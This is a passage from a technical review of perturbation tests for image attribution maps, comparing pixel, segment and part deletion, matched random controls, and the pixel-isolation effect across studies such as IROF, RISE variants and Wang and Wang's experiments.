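To delete regions in order, a tester must turn a map of pixel scores into a ranking of regions, unless the explanation method ranks regions itself, as XRAI does. Suppose region A has one pixel scored 0.9 and three scored 0, while region B has four pixels scored 0.3. A tester who deletes single pixels removes A's highest-scoring pixel first, then all of B, then the rest of A. Ranking the regions by their highest pixel score also puts A first, but ranking them by their mean score puts B first, with 0.30 against 0.225.

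Adding up the scores gives the same order as averaging them if all the regions are the same size, but not otherwise. A third region, C, with sixteen pixels scored 0.1, shows the difference:

| Region | Pixel scores | Highest | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 four times | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.1 sixteen times | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

The highest pixel gives the order A, B, C. The mean gives B, A, C, and the sum gives C, B, A.

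The right rule for ranking regions depends on what the curve's horizontal axis measures. Suppose the pixel scores are exact and additive, so that deleting a region lowers the output by the sum of its scores. If the axis counts regions, ranking by the sum makes the curve fall fastest, because deleting C lowers the output most. If the axis shows the share of the image removed, ranking by the mean makes it fall fastest, because the mean measures the drop per pixel and deleting C removes sixteen pixels. The highest pixel score measures neither the total drop nor the drop per pixel, and one noisy value can put a whole region at the top.

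When pixel scores can be negative, the tester must also choose whether to average the scores themselves or their absolute values. If half of a region's pixels score 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the first mean is 0 and the second is 0.5, so the region looks irrelevant under one rule and important under the other.

### IROF: deleting segments in order

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, built a deletion test around segments. The name stands for "iterative removal of features". The test has six steps:

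1. Divide the image into L segments. Rieger and Hansen used SLIC with 300 segments.
2. Score each segment by the mean importance of its pixels, which is the sum of their absolute scores divided by their number.
3. Sort the segments from the highest mean to the lowest.
4. Replace the top l segments with the mean colour of the dataset and record the class score, for l = 0, 1, …, L.
5. Divide each of these class scores by the score for the intact image.
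6. Take the area over the resulting curve (AOC), and average it over all N test images.

For an explanation method e, this gives:

IROF(e) = (1/N) · Σ_{n=1}^{N} AOC( F(X_n⁽ˡ⁾)_y / F(X_n⁽⁰⁾)_y ), with l running from 0 to L

Here X_n⁽ˡ⁾ is image n with its top l segments replaced, and F(·)_y is the network's score for class y. Suppose the score goes from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 as three segments are replaced. Dividing by the initial score gives the curve 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, and the area over it is 0.50. An image that starts at 0.4 and loses the same fractions also gets 0.50, so images on which the network is very confident don't dominate the average.

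The main reason for using segments is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information. Removing one pixel from a dog's ear leaves the ear intact and shouldn't change the model's output. Rieger and Hansen conclude that a single pixel's score doesn't indicate how important the whole feature is, and that removing coherent segments avoids this problem. The argument applies to features that are visible patches of similar colour, but it is weaker for a texture that runs across many segments.

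IROF ranks segments by importance per pixel but draws its curve against the number of segments. As the example with region C showed, the two don't match when segments differ in size. The mismatch is probably small with SLIC, but it would matter more with semantic segments, where one segment might be the sky and another a bird's eye.

To compare IROF with older tests, Rieger and Hansen measured how well each one could tell a real map from a random ranking. They removed the top 10% of segments, or the same number of pixels, and ran a paired t-test against random removal. A larger t means a clearer separation. These are the results for gradient maps on forty images:

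| Unit | Replacement | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments (IROF) | Mean colour | 5.44 | 0.000004 |
| Squares (Samek and colleagues) | Mean colour | 2.77 | 0.009 |
| Pixels | Mean colour | 2.10 | 0.04 |
| Pixels | Black | 1.92 | 0.06 |
| Segments (IROF) | Black | 1.58 | 0.12 |

Segments separated the map from chance far better than pixels or squares did when the deleted areas were replaced with the mean colour, but they did worst of all with black, so their advantage depends on the replacement value. Rieger and Hansen write that all five p-values are below 0.05, but both p-values for black are above it.

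Distinguishing a map from a random ranking is also a weak test. Rieger and Hansen ran IROF on an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using the network. On ResNet101, the random ranking scored 61.0, the edge detector 74.5, gradient maps 75.6 and Grad-CAM 77.8. The edge detector thus achieved about four fifths of Grad-CAM's lead over the random ranking, presumably because segments with strong edges often belong to the object. On photographs of skin lesions, the edge detector (30.3) beat gradient maps (25.7) and integrated gradients (29.2). Tests that use segments should therefore include an edge map as a control alongside the random ranking.

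The number of segments was an ad hoc choice. A second segmentation algorithm, Quickshift, gave similar results in preliminary experiments, but Rieger and Hansen say that a more thorough study would be needed to show that the choice doesn't matter. They also note that text and recordings of brain activity have no natural division into segments.

### How far pixel and segment deletion agree

A method can do well on pixel deletion and badly on segment deletion. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) describe a method that finds the few pixels whose removal disturbs the network most. It would score very well on pixel deletion, but those pixels may be scattered over many segments, and averaging the attributions within each segment dilutes them. Another method might find the right regions but not the most sensitive pixels inside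 them, so it would do well on segment deletion and badly on pixel deletion. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the second method's attribution maps may be more useful in some cases, since they are likely to be less noisy and easier to read.

Their benchmark ran fourteen attribution methods on eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. The scores from pixel deletion and IROF agreed more closely on small images than on large ones, partly because of segment size. They asked SLIC for about 100 segments per image, so a segment has around 500 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide but only around 8 in a digit image 28 pixels wide, where the two tests remove nearly the same pixels.

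The disagreement on photographs shouldn't be attributed to the unit alone, because the tests also removed different amounts of the image. The pixel test stopped at 15% to limit the damage, whereas IROF continued until every segment was removed. The disagreement was also only partial. In a pilot on 64 ImageNet photographs, Gevaert and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two tests, so they kept IROF and dropped pixel deletion.

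In the same pilot, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP, a method based on a modified backward pass, on most of the tests, but DeepSHAP clearly beat it on IROF. This is surprising because a test on regions might be expected to favour Grad-CAM's smooth blobs over DeepSHAP's fine-grained maps. DeepSHAP also did better on a test that counts how many top-ranked pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. It did well on IROF possibly because specks of high and low attribution average out to quite accurate segment scores. In the ResNet18 used, Grad-CAM's cells are also coarser than the segments, since each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a segment is equivalent to about 22 by 22. A fine-grained map can therefore do well on a region test, as long as its specks are denser in the regions that matter.

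Segments also make some tests more stable. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of n pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting drop in output. Gevaert and colleagues used 100 random sets per image, a tiny sample of the possible sets in a photograph. They also built a version that removes random sets of segments. They ran both versions 100 times on the same images and compared the average score with its variation between runs. On the larger images, the segment version had a much better signal-to-noise ratio. However, it adds up the segments' mean attributions, so a large segment counts no more than a small one with the same mean.

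### When the explanation has its own unit

Many explanation methods perturb the image themselves and have to choose a unit for doing so. The method in *Making Sense of Dependence* divides the image into a grid, hides random combinations of cells and scores each cell by how strongly the output depends on whether it is visible. The paper varied the grid while keeping the tests the same, using the network MobileNetV2 and averaging over 27 runs with different sampling settings:

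| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

Increasing the grid from 36 cells to 100 improved the deletion score by about 7% and worsened the insertion score by about 15%. This fits the paper's claim that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. But a finer grid also has more cells to score, so the cells' scores may be noisier unless the number of masked images increases too.

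Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied the components of RISE to see which ones matter. They compared its original grid of 7 by 7 cells with 49 SLIC segments. They also replaced its formula for turning the network's outputs into scores with the formulas of other methods, including LIME and SHAP.

In addition, they varied how segment scores become pixel scores. The usual way is to give every pixel in a segment the same score. RISE instead uses soft masks, which hide a segment's centre fully and fade out towards its edges. If w_s is the score of segment s, and M_s(p) is how strongly its mask hides pixel p, the pixel's score is a weighted average:

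w_p = Σ_s w_s · M_s(p) / Σ_s M_s(p)

A pixel in the middle of a segment gets roughly that segment's score, and a pixel near a border gets a blend of its neighbours' scores.

Pihlgren and Främling explained the predictions of three networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. They measured the area under the curve when the least important pixels go first, minus the area when the most important go first, so higher is better. The figures are percentages, averaged over several ways of choosing the masks, and all four rows use the same smoothing filter:

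| Segments | Pixel scores | RISE formula | LIME formula | SHAP formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Same within a cell | 15.8 | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Grid | Blended | 17.8 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| SLIC | Same within a segment | 18.0 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| SLIC | Blended | 18.8 | 18.2 | 18.3 |

Changing the formula on the plain grid changed the score by at most 1.2 points. Switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, probably because SLIC's segments are less likely to mix object and background. The number of masks mattered more than either change. With random masks and the RISE formula, the score rose from 16.0 with 50 masks to 25.6 with several thousand.

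Blending helped in every case. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since the test deletes pixels and has to order those with equal scores arbitrarily. But each step deletes about five cells' worth of pixels and usually splits only one cell, so ties are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

These results make many published comparisons harder to interpret. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE on a grid with LIME on superpixels, so their scores reflect the choice of segments as well as the methods. The remedy is to give every method the same segments and number of masks, and then compare the formulas.

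### Removing object parts

Some classifiers provide part-based explanations, such as how much a bird's head, wing and tail each contributed to the predicted species. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested whether such explanations are true of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and mix information across all of them. Because of this mixing, evidence credited to the wing may come from the rest of the bird.

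Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with the mean colour and measured how much evidence the classifier assigned to it afterwards. On 200 test photographs of birds, five existing classifiers still assigned the missing parts 66% to 86% of the original evidence. They then built a classifier that processes each part separately, and the figure fell to 6%.

A further test compared the contribution a classifier assigns to each part with the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the new classifier and at most 0.34 for the others. Deleting parts in order of assigned contribution gave the new classifier a result 15.7 points better than deleting them in random order, compared with a gain of 12.0 points for the best of the others. For insertion, the gains were 16.7 and 10.4 points.

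The high correlation partly follows from the new classifier's design, because its output is an exact sum of terms for single parts and pairs of parts, and each term depends only on the pixels it is credited to. The comparison is also between different classifiers, each with its own parts, rather than between explanations of one network. Still, processing parts separately doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Another classifier in the comparison, SOP, also encodes groups of patches separately and kept only 12% of the evidence after removal, yet its rank correlation was 0.04.

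A test can be more thorough when there are few units. The new classifier divides a bird into six parts, so a tester can remove each part alone and each of the 15 pairs, and could even try all 64 combinations. Trying every combination is infeasible with 50,000 pixels or 300 segments.

Parts can also be swapped between images, because the same part exists in other images. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part with the same part from an image of another class. On the datasets with finely divided classes, such as bird species, the evidence from the new part pointed to the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5%. The evidence therefore moved with the pixels, which deletion alone can't show.

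### Very small evidence in very large images

Pathologists work with scanned tissue slides that contain billions of pixels; the slides Danese and colleagues used have between 1.0 and 5.5 billion. In high-resolution images, the evidence for a prediction may fill less than 0.01% of the area. In a billion-pixel image, 0.01% is a square about 316 pixels wide.

An ordinary deletion curve is too coarse for an image of a billion pixels. If each step removes 1% of the image, the first step deletes 10 million pixels and may remove all the evidence. A map that ranks the tumour first would then get the same score as one that ranks it behind nine million irrelevant pixels. Danese and colleagues therefore space the steps logarithmically, so that the curve includes very small fractions of the image as well as large ones. For whole slides, they remove between 0.1% and 10% of the tissue patches, each 224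 pixels wide, and average the predicted probability of a tumour along the curve.

On photographs of defective industrial products, this score was 0.927 for a random map, 0.818 for a sliding window and 0.737 for the paper's own method (lower is better). Scores with logarithmic steps aren't comparable to scores with even steps, because logarithmic steps give the stretch from 0.01% to 0.1% of the image as much weight as the stretch from 1% to 10%.

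The explanation can also be too coarse. A 16 by 16 grid on an image 8,192 pixels wide has cells of 512 by 512 pixels, much larger than a small lesion. Danese and colleagues made artificial images containing a single target between 16 and 256 pixels wide. On the largest images, methods whose cells grow with the image placed their top-ranked pixel on the target at most 7% of the time.

Their own method did so at least 99.5% of the time by searching from coarse to fine. It divides the image into 16 squares, replaces each in turn with a very coarse version of itself and measures the change in output. It then splits every square whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect, and continues down to squares 8 pixels wide. This search can fail when the evidence is redundant. For example, if either of two tumours is enough for the diagnosis, the method may never split the squares that contain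 them.

### Which question each unit answers

A perturbation test cannot detect errors smaller than the unit it perturbs. Shuffling a map's pixel scores within each segment leaves its IROF score unchanged but may greatly change its pixel-deletion score. Tests with larger units therefore evaluate explanations at a coarser scale, and their results depend more on how the boundaries are drawn.

| Unit | What a deletion test on it asks | Main risk |
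|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | Did the map find the pixels whose joint removal changes the output most? | The output may fall while the object remains visible |
| Fixed squares | Did the map find the places the network needs, at this scale? | The squares cut across objects, and their size is arbitrary |
| Superpixels | Did the map find the visible patches the network needs? | Colour decides the boundaries, and an edge map may score well |
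| Semantic segments and object parts | Does the network need this particular thing? | The test can't show which pixels inside the segment matter |

If a doctor wants to know whether a network relies on the tumour, the natural unit is the region inside the tumour's outline, and a good score on single pixels is weak evidence. Pixels are a better unit for an engineer who wants to know which small changes could disrupt the network's output.

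## Deleting points compared with deleting regions

Deleting 9,000 scattered pixels removes less of what a photograph shows than deleting a connected region of the same size, but it can lower a network's output faster. A deletion test may therefore give better scores to maps whose top-ranked pixels lie far apart, whether or not those pixels matter most.

### Counting the borders

Call each side shared by a removed pixel and a kept one a border. Blacking out a 4×4 block of pixels creates 16 borders, 4 along each side of the block, while blacking out 16 pixels that don't touch each other creates 64, 4 around each pixel. In general, an s×s block creates 4s borders, and the same number of isolated pixels creates 4s².

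The gap widens as the tester removes more pixels. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 9,000 pixels are about 18% of the image. Removing them as a single square creates about 380 borders between removed and kept pixels. If the tester picks them at random instead, some will touch, so each has on average 4(1 − q) kept neighbours, where q is the share of the image removed. This gives about 29,500 borders.

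Blacking out a pixel beside a bright one creates a sharp edge that wasn't in the photograph, and convolutional networks respond strongly to edges. The filters in VGG-16 cover 3×3 pixels. Blacking out a 4×4 block creates 32 filter positions that cover both deleted and kept pixels, while blacking out 16 well-separated pixels creates 144.

Yet the scattered missing pixels hide less than the square does. When 18% of the pixels are missing at random, only about one in a thousand of the missing pixels has lost all four neighbours, so a viewer can guess most of the missing values from the surrounding pixels. A viewer can't do this in the middle of a black square 95 pixels wide, because the surrounding pixels are missing too.

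Experiments with noisy images suggest that networks cope badly with damage spread across an image. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), mild noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0%, but people's only from 80.5% to 75.1%, so most of the information must still have been in the images. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that noise hurt networks more than blur did, while the reverse was true for people. These results are only a parallel to deletion, because noise changes every pixel a little, while deletion changes some pixels completely.

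In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) blacked out the most important pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured the change in VGG-16's output. For several attribution methods, removing the pixels ranked most important changed the output about as much as removing random pixels. They blamed this on the many separate artefacts that random removal creates. They switched to removing the least important pixels first and treating a smaller change in output as better. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*.

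Reversing the order, so that the lowest-ranked pixels are deleted first, stops a map from gaining by the damage the deletions cause, but it may turn the advantage of scattered maps into a handicap. Deleting pixels from all over the picture creates many borders, each of which now counts against the map, whereas deleting a whole stretch of sky creates few.

### Wang and Wang's experiments

In the fullest study of the effect, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) ran pixel flipping on VGG-16 with the ImageNet validation photographs. They masked pixels in the order given by each of six attribution methods and in random order, and recorded the score of the true class. They did this once with zeros as the replacement value and once with random noise.

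Random masking lowered the score faster at first than masking in Grad-CAM's order, although a random order should do worst. This advantage faded only as more of the image was masked. Of the six methods, gradient maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation always did better than Grad-CAM, excitation backpropagation and linear approximation, which produce smooth maps. The better-scoring methods pick out isolated pixels, as random masking does, while the others pick out adjoining pixels. Wang and Wang use the term "pixel isolation" to mean that pixels close in the ranking are not close in the image.

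The split alone doesn't prove that isolation helped. Gradient maps highlight pixels where a small change moves the score, so they might have done better because they are more faithful. That is harder to argue for guided backpropagation. Its maps changed little when Khakzar and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, so they can't depend much on what the network has learned.

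Wang and Wang combined random masking with Grad-CAM masking to separate the effects of isolation and location. They masked n pixels at random from the N pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This is ordinary Grad-CAM masking when n equals N, and random masking when N is the whole image. They varied N from 15,000 to 30,000, and n from 0 to N.

They also proved how much the mixture resembles Grad-CAM masking. A random draw includes each of Grad-CAM's top n pixels with probability n/N, so on average Grad-CAM would also have masked a share n/N of the masked pixels. The table gives this share and the approximate number of borders for 9,000 masked pixels.

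| How the tester picks 9,000 pixels | Share also in Grad-CAM's top 9,000 | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's top 9,000, if they form a square | 100% | 380 |
| At random from Grad-CAM's top 20,000 | 45% | 19,800 |
| At random from the whole image | 18% | 29,500 |

The mixtures lowered the score faster than either pure method. They beat random masking despite creating fewer borders, so the location of the masked pixels matters. They also beat Grad-CAM masking, although they replaced many of its top pixels with lower-ranked ones, so something other than Grad-CAM's ranking must have helped lower the score. Wang and Wang conclude that isolation and location both contribute greatly.

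The mixtures' lead over Grad-CAM was largest when n was about half of N. The border count predicts this, because n pixels drawn from a region of N create about 4n(1 − n/N) borders, which is highest at n = N/2. But this is weak confirmation, because the mixture and Grad-CAM mask the same pixels at n = 0 and n = N, so the largest gap has to fall somewhere in between.

Wang and Wang acknowledge that the experiment can't fully isolate the cause. The result depends on the area the masked pixels come from, how isolated they are, and how many there are. Changing any one of these changes another, so they fixed the number and compromised on the other two. This leaves room for another explanation. Grad-CAM's top 9,000 pixels may cover only a dog's head, while masking 9,000 pixels drawn from its top 20,000 thins out the whole dog. If the head and the body are each enough for the answer "dog", masking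 the mixture could have the larger effect because it weakens both, even if borders did no harm.

A useful next experiment would compare masking 9,000 of the same 20,000 pixels individually, in 2×2 blocks and in 4×4 blocks. Larger blocks would create fewer borders while keeping the number of masked pixels and their general location the same. If the score fell more slowly with larger blocks, coverage of the whole dog couldn't easily explain the difference.

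The deletion score must depend on which pixels are chosen as well as how scattered they are, because scattered pixels can also score badly. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) trained masks to explain ResNet-18, some with a penalty on raggedness and some without. On deletion, where lower is better, the masks trained with the penalty scored 0.13, the same as a random mask. Two kinds of grainy gradient map scored better, at 0.08 and 0.10, but the masks trained without the penalty scored worst, at 0.21.

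Wang and Wang recorded both accuracy and the score, although they argue that accuracy is misleading even for a linear classifier. Suppose one input adds 2 to the score for class A and 2.45 to the score for class B, and a second adds 1 to A and nothing to B. The classifier predicts A, by 3 to 2.45. Masking the first input, which matters more to A, leaves A ahead by 1 to 0, but masking the second puts A behind by 2 to 2.45. Masking inputs in the correct order of importance to A can therefore take more steps to change the prediction than masking them in an incorrect order.

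The results also suggest a drawback to stopping pixel deletion early, as Gevaert and colleagues did at 15% of the image. Stopping early avoids nearly empty images, but it keeps the part of the curve where isolation may distort the comparison most. Random masking had its advantage over Grad-CAM at the start of the curve, and by the border formula, removing 15% of the pixels at random already creates about half the maximum number of borders that random removal can produce.

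### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the mixing experiment on a vision transformer or another current architecture. There is some reason to expect a similar effect, because many vision transformers cut a photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Removing 18% of the pixels at random will almost certainly damage every patch, while removing a square region of the same area affects at most 49. But a network trained on noisy or partly hidden images might tolerate scattered holes well. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested deletion on a vision transformer, but it varied the replacement value, not how scattered the deleted pixels were.

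Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) come closest to a repeat in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks to recognize defect patterns in wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer are faulty. They then deleted pixels from 198 images, both in the order given by an explanation map and in random order, using one trained copy of each network. Swin is a transformer that keeps a grid-like structure, as convolutional networks do. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all of a transformer's layers into one explanation map.

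| Network | Map | Deletion with the map (lower is better) | Deletion of random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM did about as well as random pixels on the first three networks, which resembles the earlier findings on VGG-16. But on ResNet18, Grad-CAM marked nearly the same blob in the upper left whatever the defect. A map that doesn't depend on the image should do no better than chance, so isolation may have little to do with the result here.

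The ViT-Tiny result limits the isolation argument. The network divides the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so rollout's map is made of small blocks, yet it beat random pixels by a wide margin. Jia and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on this network, and it scored 0.492, again close to random. At least on these images, then, a connected map can easily beat scattered pixels if it finds the right places.

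### Matching the control to the explanation

Deleting a control's pixels has to cause the same kind of damage as deleting the pixels selected by the explanation it checks. Suppose a network's output equals the total evidence in the visible pixels, minus 0.05 for every border between a removed and a kept pixel. One map selects 16 isolated pixels that each carry 0.1 of evidence, and another selects a 4×4 block of pixels that each carry 0.2. The average pixel in the image carries 0.025.

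| What the tester deletes | Evidence lost | Damage from borders | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first map's isolated pixels | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Random isolated pixels | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| The second map's block | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| A random block | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The map of isolated pixels causes the larger total drop, although it includes half as much evidence as the block. Its drop is 1.2 larger than the drop from deleting random isolated pixels, and the block's is 2.8 larger than the drop from deleting a random block, so comparing each map with its matched control ranks them correctly. Comparing the block with random isolated pixels instead would shrink its margin to 0.4 and make it look barely better than chance. In a real network the two kinds of damage won't simply add up, so subtracting a control is only a rough correction.

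Explanations that select points should therefore be compared with random points, and explanations that select regions with random regions of the same area and shape. IROF partly meets this requirement by comparing top-ranked segments with random ones. Jaheen's test on mammograms also matches shape, by moving the lesion's outline elsewhere in the breast.

A colonoscopy study shows how much a control can change the conclusion, even when it is matched only for area. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) trained networks to detect polyps and tested five class-activation maps, a family that includes Grad-CAM. For each of 1,000 images, they replaced the top 20% of pixels with a mean colour and measured the drop in the raw score for "polyp". As a control, they deleted an equal area at random, 20 times per image. They also reported results separately for the 172 images with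 a calibrated score of at least 0.90.

| What they deleted | Drop, 172 high-scoring images | Drop, all 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's top 20% | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| Grad-CAM++'s top 20% | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| XGrad-CAM's top 20% | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| HiResCAM's top 20% | 1.66 | 0.32 |
| Eigen-CAM's top 20% | 1.69 | −0.19 |
| A random 20% | 1.91 | 0.56 |

On the high-scoring images, deleting the top pixels of any of the five maps lowered the score, but random deletion, shown in the last row, lowered it more. Without that row, all five maps would seem to have passed. The confidence intervals for random deletion, HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM overlap on those images, but over all 1,000 images, random deletion clearly lowered the score more than deletion guided by any of the maps. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco conclude that a drop in the score can't establish that a map has found anything specific.

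HiResCAM and Eigen-CAM had their hottest point inside the polyp in about 95% of the high-scoring images, so it would be odd if they had found less of the evidence than chance. They might have done worse than random deletion because the randomly deleted pixels were isolated from one another. The protocol specifies the area of the random deletion but not its shape. If the random pixels were scattered, they would create about 42,000 borders between deleted and intact pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, compared with about 460 for a single square of the same area. Repeating the control with random blobs would help test this explanation.

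The network is another possible cause. Of the 721 polyp images it trained on, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, whereas the 1,000 test images showed ordinary polyps. Most of the test images didn't reach the 0.90 threshold, and there is little evidence for a map to highlight in an image that the network doesn't recognize.

The random shift test from spatial statistics offers a way to match shape exactly. *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression* (2026) describes this test, which checks whether two spatial patterns are related by holding one still and sliding the other by random amounts. A tester could hold the photograph still and slide the explanation's region across it, deleting whatever the region covers each time. If every position were equally likely to give the largest drop, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the original position gave a larger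 drop than all of 19 random shifts.

Shifting a region can push part of it past the edge of the image. One solution is to bring that part back in on the opposite side, but this can cut the region in two and add borders. *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* (2019) reports that in ordinary spatial data such cuts make the test find relationships too often. The alternative is to use only a central part of the window, which avoids the cuts but makes real relationships harder to detect. For explanations, a tester could allow only shifts that keep the whole region inside the image, although this leaves few possible positions for a large region.

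A tester can also use a shifted copy of a whole attribution map as the control. The shifted map is as smooth or grainy as the original, so it produces nearly the same number of borders at every step of the deletion curve. The tester can then compare Grad-CAM with shifted Grad-CAM maps and a gradient map with shifted gradient maps, instead of comparing both with the same random pixels.

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a shifted region will often land on background. A map that always marks the centre could therefore beat its shifted copies without using the network. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* by using a centred blob and an edge map as controls, alongside a random map. They tested explanations of a network that detects AI-generated photographs, and deleted the same kind of patches for every map. Of seventeen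 maps, including the blob and the edge map, twelve beat the random map on edited photographs and eight did on fully generated ones.

On the generated photographs, the centred blob did worse than the random map by 0.058, and a version of Grad-CAM for vision transformers did worse by 0.042. This Grad-CAM therefore seems worse than uninformative when compared with the random map, but it scored about the same as the blob. The random map's advantage may not come from borders, because Kuturin and colleagues blurred the patches instead of blacking them out. Signs of AI generation are also spread over the whole picture, so scattered patches will catch more of them.

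A pixel-deletion test can also scatter a region explanation by accident. If the explanation gives every pixel in a region the same score, the test needs a rule for breaking ties. Breaking them at random thins out the region like one of Wang and Wang's mixtures, while going row by row removes connected strips, so the same explanation could get two different scores. Tomczyk and colleagues spread each bird part's contribution evenly over its pixels for such a test. Their deletion score was 17.2, against 9.1 for Grad-CAM on a different classifier (lower is better). They point out that pixel deletion gives better scores to maps that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels, whereas their explanation gives each part a single value by design.

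### Is sensitivity to scattered changes real behaviour?

One could argue that nothing needs correcting, because the network really does change its output when scattered pixels are deleted, and a faithful explanation should describe the network as it is, including behaviour that makes no sense to people. Wang and Wang stress that networks may rely on textures or on patterns too faint for people to see. On this view, gradient maps beat Grad-CAM because they describe VGG-16 better.

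The reply is right that the sensitivity belongs to the network, and an engineer whose camera has faulty pixels needs to know about it. But people usually want a map to explain the decision on the intact photograph, which contains none of the borders. In the example with 16 pixels, the network's output falls by 0.05 for each border, yet this rule contributes nothing to the output on the original image. A test that counts the fall as evidence for the map is therefore measuring how the network responds to damaged images.

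Deleting random points for comparison helps to interpret this sensitivity. If random points lower the output as much as the map's points do, the network is fragile to scattered damage in general, and the test gives no reason to think that the map's pixels are special. If the map's points lower the output much more than equally scattered random ones, their location matters. Even then, a black dot might lower the output by creating evidence for another class, for example by looking like an eye, rather than by removing evidence for the original class.

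To tell these cases apart, a tester can delete the same pixels again but fill them in to match their surroundings, for example by inpainting. If the output now barely changes, the black dots and their borders probably caused most of the earlier drop. If the output still falls well below its level when random points are deleted and filled the same way, the missing content is the more likely cause.

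## Preserving points compared with preserving regions

Keeping scattered pixels samples the whole picture, while keeping a connected region preserves one part of it in full. Suppose a tester keeps 10% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, or about 5,000 pixels. Kept as a single square patch, they show an area about 71 pixels wide with its texture and edges intact. Spread evenly over the picture, they contain about as much information as a thumbnail 71 pixels wide, in which a person could probably still recognize a dog.

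But the tester leaves each scattered pixel in its original place, surrounded by filling, instead of shrinking the picture. A convolutional network starts from small windows, often 3 by 3 pixels. If the tester keeps 10% of the pixels at random, the chance that a given window is entirely original is one in a billion, while the patch contains 4,761 entirely original windows. A network trained on whole photographs therefore receives familiar patterns from the patch and almost none from the points, unless the filling restores them.

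A set of pixels has the same borders with the rest of the image whether the tester keeps it or deletes it. The isolation effect, which makes the output fall quickly when the tester deletes scattered pixels, should therefore worsen their score in a preservation test.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, built an explanation method directly on preservation. A sufficient input subset is a set of inputs S that keeps the network's output at or above a chosen threshold τ when everything else is masked:

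f(x_S) ≥ τ

The preserved set must also contain nothing unnecessary, so dropping any input from it takes the output below τ. Masking replaces an input with its average value over the dataset, because zeros affected the predictions more.

Nobody can try every subset of a large input, so the method searches backwards:

1. Start with every input visible. Try masking each one in turn, then permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the output highest.
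2. Repeat until nothing is visible, and record the order.
3. Restore the inputs in reverse order, last masked first, until the output reaches τ. The restored inputs form a subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original input and search the rest for another, stopping when the remaining inputs no longer reach τ.

Suppose a network has four inputs a, b, c and d, all equal to 1, and outputs the larger of 0.9·a·b and 0.8·c. Masking sets an input to 0, and τ is 0.7. The search first masks c and d, because the output stays at 0.9 without them, then masks a and b. Restoring a and b brings the output back to 0.9, so they form the first subset. With a and b masked, c alone gives 0.8, so it forms the second.

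The first subset in this example contains both a and b, although c alone would have been enough. A subset is minimal if nothing can be dropped from it, even if a smaller one exists. Working backwards still has an advantage over adding the most helpful input at each step, which could miss the pair because neither a nor b helps on its own.

### Classifying images from 5% of their pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran this search on CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. In images that three networks had classified with at least 99% confidence, they looked for subsets of pixels that kept the confidence at that level. The subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels, and looked like scattered coloured dots.

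The ImageNet photographs had 89,401 pixels each, so one search would have taken about 4 billion runs of the network. A faster version of the search ranks all the remaining pixels with a single gradient computation and masks 100 at a time. Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, needed 9% of the image on average to stay at 90% confidence.

To measure accuracy, they kept only the pixels that survived the search longest, 5% of each image on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, and replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour. They also trained new networks on only these pixels. As a control, they repeated both the accuracy test and the training with randomly chosen pixels.

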